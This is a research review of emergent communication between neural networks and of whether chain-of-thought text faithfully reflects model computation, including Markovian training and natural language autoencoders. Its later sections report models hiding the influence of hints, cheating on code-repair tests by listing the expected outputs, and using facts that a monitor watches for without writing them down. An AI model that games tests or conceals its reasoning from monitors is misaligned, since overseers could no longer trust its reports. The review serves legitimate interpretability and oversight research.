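### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used a two-way version of the game in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One network, the answerer, sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible objects. The other, the questioner, can't see the object but has a task, such as finding out its colour and shape. The questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. After two of these exchanges, the questioner guesses.

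The researchers kept a fifth of the objects out of training. Every version of the game reached perfect accuracy on the training objects, but results on the new ones varied a lot:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

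With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. The answerer had no codes for objects missing from training.

When the answerer had twelve symbols, enough for one per attribute value, the questioner used its first symbol to convey the task. The answerer used its two replies jointly to number the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply meant nothing by itself. Symbols had consistent meanings only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the previous round.

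Counting the possible messages shows why both restrictions were needed. Two replies from four symbols allow 4 × 4 = 16 messages, exactly enough for the 16 pairs of values. An answerer with memory could still learn the task from the first question and match the 16 messages to the pairs in any way. Without memory, its reply to question symbol X depends only on X and the object. There are three pairs of attributes to ask about, and each needs a different pair of question symbols, so X must be used in two tasks, such as colour with shape and colour with style. Each task needs all 16 messages, so the reply to X can depend only on the attribute the two tasks share, which is colour.

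So the narrow vocabulary helped produce structure, but only when combined with the loss of memory. Under both restrictions, no other kind of code could work for all 64 objects.

The resulting code is simple to use with a table. Y means "what shape?" and X means "what colour?" A reply of 2 to Y means square, and a reply of 4 to X means red. The same reply can mean different things depending on the question: 1 means triangle after Y and blue after X. An outsider cannot guess any of this from the symbols, as the relabelling argument implies.

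### Long messages that say little

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural networks would likewise use shorter messages for more frequent objects. The speaker network had to identify 1,000 objects. The most common came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the setting closest to written language, the alphabet had 40 symbols, including one to end the message, and a message could be up to 30 symbols long.

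The networks gave the most frequent objects the longest messages, the opposite of what people do. Their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, compared with 2.3 for the best possible code, 3.7 for common English words and 21.3 for random typing.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the problem to the listener. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages, but untrained listeners could more easily tell apart the kind of long messages that trained speakers sent, because their internal representations of those messages were further apart. The speaker also had no penalty for length. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and frequent objects got shorter messages. But fewer training runs succeeded, and with a large enough penalty the networks never learned to communicate.

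The long messages were mostly padding, with many repeated symbols. Identifying an object takes about 7.5 bits on average, given how often each one came up. The messages spread this over an average of 29.4 symbols, or about a quarter of a bit per symbol, although with 39 usable symbols each could carry up to 5.3 bits. Chains of thought are also longer than their information requires, so this kind of padding isn't unique to models that learned from human prose.

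Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, measured information instead of length. Their speaker saw an eight-bit number, and the listener saw its last k bits and had to output the whole number. The speaker could send one of 1,024 symbols, enough to convey all eight bits, although the listener needed only the other 8 − k. In successful runs, the entropy of the messages stayed close to this minimum, and if it started too high, it fell toward the minimum during training. In a second game, the networks sorted pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes, and the messages carried little more than the class.

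This is some of the best evidence for a pressure toward low information, because nobody penalised the networks for sending more. The pressure was stronger when training treated the messages more strictly as separate symbols. When training allowed soft blends of symbols, the messages carried more information than the task required.

But a code that saves bits this way depends on what the listener already knows. If the listener has the last four bits of an eight-bit number, the message covers only the first four, so an outsider who decodes it perfectly still has only half the number.

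The pattern also did not hold when the listener could see the whole number and needed no message. The speaker's messages still carried considerable information about the number, but Kharitonov and colleagues could shuffle them without affecting performance, so the listener's answer didn't depend on them. Someone who decoded the messages might easily have assumed that the listener was using that information.

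More recent work suggests the finding is less general. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) generated many different invented languages and found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and success at the task, but does not describe this as strict entropy minimisation. The languages also lacked the long tail of rare words that human languages have. Their more common symbols appeared about equally often, and then frequency fell sharply.

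### A tighter channel can remove structure

In the sculpture example, the catalogue and the attribute code needed the same number of bits, partly because each attribute had eight values, a power of two. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five shapes and five colours, in which the attribute code needs a wider channel. A catalogue of the 25 combinations needs 5 bits per message. An attribute code needs 6 bits (3 for the shape and 3 for the colour), but its users have to remember only 10 entries instead of 25.

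Their experiment had six attributes with ten values each, or a million combinations, and the speaker described them in binary messages of 19 to 25 digits. The fewest bits that could work depend on how a code groups the attributes:

| Grouping of the six attributes | Bits needed | Entries to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 24 | 60 |
| In pairs | 21 | 300 |
| In threes | 20 | 2,000 |
| All six together | 20 | 1,000,000 |

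No network solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. With 24 bits, every network above about 72,000 parameters could learn a perfectly structured code, in which each attribute had its own digits. Larger networks could also solve the task with fewer than 24 bits, but only with codes that mixed attributes together. So in this game, narrowing the channel made the code less structured. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, although the effect depends on how neatly the values fit into binary digits.

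Resnick and colleagues also expected networks above a certain size to memorise the combinations they had seen. Two did, in the runs with 23 and 24 bits. The 24-bit network, with 971,400 parameters, got every training example right and every validation example wrong. But memorisation was rare, and the researchers never found the upper limit on size they had predicted, even after testing networks with 1.5 million parameters. They suggest that the networks may have been too small to memorise so many combinations, or may have had some bias toward structure.

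### Codes that newcomers have to learn

If memory is what matters, a code should become more structured when its users can't memorise it. The linguist Simon Kirby and others have studied this through iterated learning, in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's output and then produces examples for the next. Each learner sees only part of the language and has to work out the rest.

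When learners see only some of a language's names, regular names outlast irregular ones, even if nobody prefers regularity. Suppose each learner sees the names of a random half of Kottur's 64 objects. If the names are arbitrary, each generation loses about half of the surviving originals, and only about one is left after six generations. If the language instead has a word for each attribute value, 16 of the 64 objects illustrate each word, and the chance that a learner sees none of those 16 is about one in 800,000.

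*From Signals to Structure* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Kirby and colleagues, which argues that language develops structure only when there is pressure both to tell meanings apart and to keep the language learnable. Pressure to be learnable isn't enough alone, because the easiest language to learn would use the same word for everything.

Researchers create newcomers among neural networks by periodically resetting some of the weights. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024), a review of the field, describes this as the most reliable way to get structured codes. It works in many settings, and resetting only some of the networks, or only part of one, can be enough.

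*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) comes close to directly testing learnability against bit rate. It added generations to Kottur's game, with newcomers learning the existing code, and found large gains even in the version with the smallest vocabulary and no memory. Adding newcomers doesn't change the number of available symbols, so a narrower channel can't explain the gains. But training ran longer than in the original experiment, which makes the results harder to compare with Kottur's.

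On the whole, how easily a code can be learned explains its structure better than bit rate does. A smaller vocabulary made the code more structured in Kottur's game when the answerer also lost its memory, but a tighter channel made it less structured in Resnick's. Replacing learners has increased structure much more consistently.

Galke and Raviv also compare the pressures on people with those on networks. The standard game rewards successful communication and not much else, so researchers have to add any pressure to save effort, teach newcomers, or take turns speaking and listening. The pressure of limited memory is largely missing too, because most networks have ample room to memorise an unstructured code. Simply shrinking them tends to stop them learning. Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages, but larger populations of networks didn't do so until researchers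 gave the networks different learning rates or linked each network's speaking to its listening.

Networks with more structured codes did better on new objects, once the measure of structure allowed for several forms with the same meaning. Galke and Raviv credit this finding to Conklin and Smith in 2022. Structure had earlier seemed to have no benefit, because codes that scored poorly for it handled new objects just as well. The usual score, topographic similarity, measures whether similar objects get similar messages, and a structured code can score badly when its forms vary in this way.

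Some recent experiments use language models as the players. *From Signals to Structure* describes a 2025 study in which language models passed an invented language from one generation to the next. At first each signal named a whole object, but over the generations the signals developed meaningful parts, as Kirby's theory predicts. Because language models have already learned languages made of reusable words, this result is weaker evidence about networks that start from nothing.

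### Strangers and human categories

Separate symbols might also help networks with different experience understand one another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Messages Improve Communication Efficiency among Isolated Intelligent Agents*, trained each speaker-listener pair mostly on one class of images, then had each speaker describe images to listeners from other pairs, which had to reconstruct them. On three image datasets, messages of 32 discrete tokens gave 32.1%, 10.6% and 3.7% less reconstruction error than plain continuous messages.

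Error generally fell as the number of tokens per message increased, which widened the channel. Continuous messages also did better than discrete ones when Chen and colleagues switched to a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its messages during training and keeps them within a common range. The discrete messages may therefore have beaten plain continuous ones because they were more regular, and regularity doesn't necessarily require a narrow channel.

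Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, looked at whether invented words divide the world up as English words do. They used 25,000 photographs in which English speakers had named an object. The networks never saw the names. The speaker had to indicate one of two objects in a photograph, and training combined three aims:

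- **Usefulness** is how often the listener picks the right object.
- **Informativeness** is how closely the listener can reconstruct the speaker's internal representation of the object.
- **Low complexity** means that the words carry few bits about what the speaker sees.

The researchers trained 270 pairs of networks with different weightings of these aims and measured how far the resulting vocabularies were from English. A distance of 0 means the words group objects exactly as English does, and the maximum is 1.

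| Aim of training | Distance from English | Difference in vocabulary size | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 0.84 | 559 words | 95% |
| Informativeness only | 0.60 | 1,687 words | 83% |
| Low complexity only | 0.99 | 381 words | 58% |
| Best mix of all three | 0.55 | 22 words | 72% |

The best mix put a weight of 0.98 on informativeness, 0.015 on low complexity and 0.005 on usefulness. A little pressure toward low complexity shrank the vocabulary to nearly the size of the English one, but improved the grouping only modestly, from 0.60 to 0.55 (lower is better). Too much pressure left the networks with one word for everything. The networks that were best at the task had words very unlike English ones, which suggests that rewarding results alone may not produce human concepts.

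Gualdoni and colleagues chose the best mix by its similarity to English, so their result shows that a fairly human-like vocabulary is possible under these pressures, but not that networks would usually develop one. Their vision system had also learned from labelled images, although they think this had little influence, since most of the 270 pairs developed vocabularies unlike human ones. Even a distance of zero wouldn't make the code readable, because the measure compares how words group objects. A code with a separate word for giraffes would score the same whether that word was "giraffe" or "symbol 2,041".

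### Translating invented codes

People may therefore need a translator to understand an invented code at all, even if it uses few bits, has reusable parts and groups objects roughly as people do. How much help they need varies.

People can sometimes guess what a new symbol means if they know enough of the others. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) let networks place each symbol at a point in a two-dimensional space. They added noise to the channel and penalized confusing two animals less than confusing an animal with a vehicle. They then showed people a map with eight of the ten symbols labelled in English and asked which of two pictures a ninth symbol meant. People chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so people only had to tell which group of labels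 the new symbol was closer to. This is evidence of readable structure, but that structure comes from arranging symbols by meaning, and people needed eight labels to use it.

Andreas and colleagues' early work on neuralese matched messages to English from the same games. UniReps' *Neural Babel* trained a translator on similar pairs. Its speaker saw five simple objects and used a list of 12 numbers to describe a rule for selecting some of them, such as "red and circle". The listener correctly judged whether an object fit the rule 99.56% of the time. The translator had more than 1.3 million labelled examples and a vocabulary of only 13 words, but it got the complete rule right 38.17% of the time. Accepting different rules that selected the same objects raised this to 43.24%. Many of the errors may be due to the translator's design, since it predicted each word separately and often produced rules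 that made no sense. When its rules did make sense, they selected the right objects 70.81% of the time. The messages were lists of continuous numbers, so these results are better evidence about the difficulty of translation than about narrow channels.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of translating without matched examples. Their speaker described photographs in six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the listener picked the right photograph from ten candidates 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the game. They trained the translator on a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions. It learned by translating text into the other language and back, then comparing the result with the original.

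The translations usually captured the main objects in a photograph but missed finer details. They scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human captions, compared with less than 0.1 for the random baseline. The scores are probably low partly because of the method or the measure, since the paper lists only 5.65 for Chinese, a language people can read. The researchers also suggest that codes with higher entropy and more varied symbols may be harder to translate. If so, using more of the channel's capacity could make a code less readable.

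Levy and colleagues also compared translations of codes from different training runs, using the same test images. The translator's performance on one code did not predict its performance on another, even when the runs differed only in their random starting weights. They concluded that each run had produced its own protocol rather than converging on a universal one.

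## Does forcing an answer through text make the text carry the reasoning?

Language models already write in a language people can read, so nobody has to translate it. It is harder to tell whether the text matches the computation behind the answer. There would be some reason to expect a match if the model could reach its answer only through the text. But in an ordinary chain of thought, the model can still attend directly to the question when it writes its answer, so it can answer without using the reasoning it wrote.

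Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the text. They set three conditions for faithful text, with P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

- **Sufficiency.** The text is enough to determine the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A|C) is low.
- **Completeness.** For someone who has the text, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the shared information I(P;A|C) is close to zero.
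- **Necessity.** Changing the text changes the answer.

The student who copies an answer and then writes out tidy working meets the first condition but not the third. Text carries the reasoning when it is necessary for reaching the answer. To test that, someone has to alter the text and see what happens to the answer, since reading transcripts can't establish it.

### What the text leaves out

In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They then measure how often the model acknowledges the hint when it changes the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites results for two reasoning models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

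In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for omissions without using hints, because hints are artificial. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. When the two places were a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both questions. For one question it compared hemispheres, and for the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was leaning toward "no" before it wrote either one.

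The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one of the two questions and its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates aren't directly comparable to the much worse hint results, because they are shares of all pairs, while the hint results cover only cases where something had already swayed the model. The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, but Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the activations before the reasoning began.

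Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They want an explanation to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant cause. They doubt that a chain of thought can do this, partly because transformers compute many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of such numbers, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes carrying digits. Because it gave that description after the answer, this is weaker evidence about reasoning written beforehand. But if the parallel-computation argument is right, a narrow channel makes faithfulness harder, because a single line of text has to leave out most of what happened.

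Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that writing loses information but argue, against critics, that a text may omit a hint without being false. They sampled many answers from three small models and measured the chance that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, it barely rose as k increased.

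The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers 16 texts, and someone overseeing a model normally sees only the one that led to its action. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time.

Their other experiment is more informative. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, kept only texts that didn't mention it, and placed them under the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely. Zaman and Srivastava reasonably take this as evidence that the text does more than justify a decision already made. It also means that text that affects the answer can pass on the effect of a hint without mentioning it, which makes the hint harder to find by reading.

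### Hiding the question

The most direct way to make the text a bottleneck is to take the question away. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the current state, and here the state is the text. Training works as follows:

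1. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of limited length, between 50 and 150 tokens depending on the task.
2. The same model starts afresh with only that text and assigns a probability to the correct answer.
3. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own text about the question, and predicts the answer from that text alone.
4. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

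R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′)

Here π is the model in training, π′ is the frozen copy, and text′ is what the frozen copy wrote. If the new text gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy's text gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training makes the model more likely to write the texts that score best among several attempts at the same question. At the same time, the model gets better at predicting answers from its own texts. A KL penalty keeps the distribution of texts it writes close to the frozen copy's.

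Because the reader has none of the writer's stored activations, information can't bypass the text through the KV cache. This setup also prevents the model from using text only to gain computing time. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve problems by giving them extra passes. A reader that sees only dots would learn nothing about the answer.

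Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on five question-answering tasks, and compared it with a version that could still see the question when it answered:

| Task | Text limit, in tokens | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
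| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU. The gains over the untrained model are large, but some of them probably come from learning to finish within the limit. In a sample addition problem, the untrained model used its tokens on general advice about adding numbers and never reached a total. The trained model wrote out every running sum and ended with "The answer is 761."

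The method's main weakness is that text can earn the reward by giving the reader the answer without the reasoning behind it. At 16.6 bits per token, 50 tokens can hold up to 830 bits, while a choice among four options takes only two. If the model can work out the answer in its activations, it can write "B" and add any justification, or none.

Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim full faithfulness. For question answering, they rely on the problems being too hard for the model to solve while it reads the question, so it has to work them out in the text. This is convincing for a sum of 15 numbers, but less so for a science question whose answer the model may remember.

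The length limit really constrains the model in only one of their tasks. The model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens of its own, and then had to predict the next 100 tokens of the article from those 50. In an example about cell death, the trained model condensed the opening sentences into ordinary English, while the untrained model commented on the article's formal style. The hypothesis predicts a readable summary like this one, but the model had also been told to write one, since its instructions were to "compress your understanding of this text".

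### Does the answer depend on the text?

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the model's answers depended on the text by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting text from either end. They compared how much accuracy each of the two versions of the model lost. On ARC-Challenge, the version without the question lost 25.0 percentage points more than the other, averaged over the kinds of damage. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

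The comparison itself accounts for some of this, since a model that can still see the question can fall back on it when the text is damaged. The results also don't show whether the text carries reasoning or just states the answer. On ARC-Challenge, cutting the beginning of the text widened the gap by 43.9 points and cutting the end widened it by 6.9, so the information the reader needed seems to have come early. Texts that give the answer first and explain it afterwards would produce that pattern.

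Addition was the exception. The version that could see the question was slightly more sensitive to damaged text, by 1.5 points, and both versions lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced. The model relied on the text even when it could see the question, presumably because neither version could add 15 numbers without writing down the running total.

How much a model's answers depend on its reasoning text is also a poor guide to how often the text mentions what influenced them. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's.

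Jia and colleagues also tried a milder form of the Markovian method. During reinforcement learning, they blocked the answer's access to the prompt only while updating the weights, so the model still had access to the question in normal use. One task was repairing faulty code, where a model can cheat by listing the outputs that the visible tests expect while its reasoning describes a genuine repair. They report that this and related changes to training made such cheating more visible in the text. This gain is more relevant to oversight than sensitivity to deleted words, because it affects whether a reader can find out what the model did.

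### Other models as readers

In Markovian training, the same network writes and reads the text, so by the relabelling argument it could earn the same reward with a private code. Such a code would mislead a different model that wasn't part of the training. If the texts help that model too, their useful content is probably not in a private code.

Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K texts to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. As training made the texts more useful to Llama, the other three models also assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers. Texts that Mistral wrote about Wikipedia articles likewise became more useful to Llama.

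This is good evidence against a code that only Llama could read, at least for the part of the text that helped. But the other models may have just copied the answer. One sample text about the weights of frogs ends by stating the difference, 108 pounds, and a model that can't do the arithmetic can still repeat that number. GPT-2's improvement is therefore strong evidence that the text states the answer readably, but weak evidence about the steps before it. A more demanding test would check whether those steps still help once the stated answer is removed. Models trained on similar text could also share associations that people don't notice, and Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

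### What kept the text in English?

According to the hypothesis, the bottleneck makes the text readable. A summary for the conference poster likewise says that the method works by "forcing the model to compress essential reasoning into interpretable text". According to the published abstract, however, the KL penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, discourage hidden codes. In this account, the bottleneck makes the model put information into the text, while the KL penalty and gradient descent keep that information in English.

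The second account is more plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Viteri and colleagues compared several ways of turning rewards into weight updates, all of which kept the KL penalty. They also compared training with and without the bottleneck, but measured accuracy and sensitivity to damage, which don't show whether the bottleneck made the text more readable.

Other parts of the set-up also favoured English. The model had learned from human text, the prompts asked for step-by-step work, and training froze the original weights and adjusted only a small set of added ones. To isolate the effect of narrowness, researchers would need to tighten the length limit with and without the KL penalty and have people read the resulting text. The Markovian Transformer is good evidence that a model can answer through a short English text with little loss in performance, but it provides almost no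 evidence on whether the text is English because it is short.

### When the model can't do without the text

The addition results suggest that hiding the question may be unnecessary if the task is hard enough. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish necessity, where a model writes its reasoning down because it can't finish the task otherwise, from propensity, where it tends to do so even when it could manage without. Monitors have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this came from necessity. The difference matters because a model could lose the tendency to write its reasoning down and still have the same limits on its serial computation.

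*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this argument. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They also asked a second language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer early but the text doesn't indicate one until late, the model is writing as though undecided after its answer is effectively settled.

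For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly needs recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the harder questions, then, the activation probe and the text reader improved at nearly the same rate. The two benchmarks differed less for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so hard questions don't guarantee a close match.

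Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer, it can keep writing after the reasoning has stopped affecting that answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often switch abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before they stop writing. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

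Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning for a task also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to have the answer to MMLU questions available earlier, so a task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from its successor. Opaque serial depth would reflect only some of this change. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version to be unaffected by ordinary reinforcement learning and prompting, so it would stay the same if a model learned to do more with the same layers.

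A more serious problem is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to do a task, yet use the fact a monitor cares about without writing it down. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning. Then they removed one entry from the record and measured how often the model was still right. If accuracy is 50% with the entry and 40% without it, the entry must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct answers.

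By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. The model couldn't have reached these diagnoses without the text, so it wasn't simply justifying an answer it already had.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the two entries affected the answer directly, after the reasoning was done. They took reasoning written without an entry and added the entry once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from the entries slightly shifting the reasoning along the way. The answer depended on the written reasoning, which was readable but didn't mention what had shifted it.

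They suggest that text will become reliable only when what a monitor is looking for takes many consecutive steps to work out. An elaborate plan to sabotage a project might qualify, but a slight bias in judging patients would not. They have not tested this, and their experiments covered harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters. They also note that a model could use the consecutive steps to write about something else.

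## Does text stay readable and true when it is trained only to carry information?

A Markovian Transformer is rewarded when its text leads to the right answer, so the text can succeed by stating that answer. In a natural language autoencoder, the text has to carry an internal state of a language model, and the reward depends on how much of that state can be recovered from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Anthropic so that people could read a model's activations in plain English, and they describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

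### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of text, and training uses three copies of the same language model:

1. A frozen copy reads some text, and the researchers record its activation list h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way up the layers.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token in a prompt that asks for a description. It then writes a description, z.
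3. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate of h. It sees neither h nor the original text.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring the estimate closer to h.

The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, and E is an average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from z to h. The verbaliser samples its words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with more reward for descriptions that lead to less error.

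The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 0.8 after.

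This method tests the hypothesis almost directly, because the channel is narrow, the state behind it is complicated, and the reward depends only on how much information gets through. In one version for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation list has 3,584 numbers, or 57,344 bits at 16 bits per number. The description can have at most 150 tokens, or about 2,500 bits. If sending a complicated state through a narrow channel is enough to make messages readable, these descriptions should end up readable regardless of where training starts. The method can't test whether networks are pushed toward narrow channels, because the researchers imposed this one.

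Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't expect the reward to make the text readable. They write that "nothing in this objective" forces it to be, and that the text needn't be related in meaning to the activation. The descriptions are still in English, so something other than the reward must explain that.

### Why the descriptions are in English

The researchers credit the starting point and a KL penalty.

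Before reinforcement learning, the researchers cut off thousands of text snippets at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This warm start taught the verbaliser to imitate English examples, and it kept their style of short paragraphs with topic headings until the end of training.

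The KL penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving away from the style it had after the warm start, because the reference model is a copy of the verbaliser from that point (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The penalty therefore discourages it from writing text that the reconstructor can use but a person can't read.

Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method and used similar supports. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a supervised warm-up followed by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty against the base model "to keep outputs coherent".

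Some runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up. The messages were carrying more information through a channel that was still narrow, but people couldn't read them. Both networks were copies of a language model that had learned from human text, so the natural-language prior wasn't enough to keep the messages readable either. An untrained verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense and it has nothing readable to build on. These were early, informal experiments that don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, but they are still some of the clearest evidence against the idea that a narrow channel makes text readable.

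With the warm start, the text seems to carry its information through its ordinary English meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden encoding by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If exact word choices had carried hidden information, translation into French should have destroyed most of it. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but these changes also removed information that anyone could read.

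The quality of the writing still fell steadily during training. In informal experiments, removing a logarithm from the reward formula made the writing substantially better and more coherent at the same reconstruction score, but slowed training. The channel was no wider, so this is another case where readability depended on the details of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code, although they haven't seen one in their main runs.

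### Evidence that the text carries real content

A description could be in good English and still be unrelated to the model's computation. The researchers tested for this by editing descriptions and checking whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude was already preparing that rhyme. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two estimated activations to Claude's real activation at the line break. When this change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended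 it with "mouse" or "house".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit is still good evidence that the networks used these words in their normal sense. If they had swapped the meanings of "rabbit" and "mouse", writing "mouse" in the description wouldn't have led Claude to write about a mouse.

The push might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided putting the desired output in the text. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed the description so that even numbers were penalised, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The set-up was fragile, though, and Claude's original behaviour didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public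 interface.

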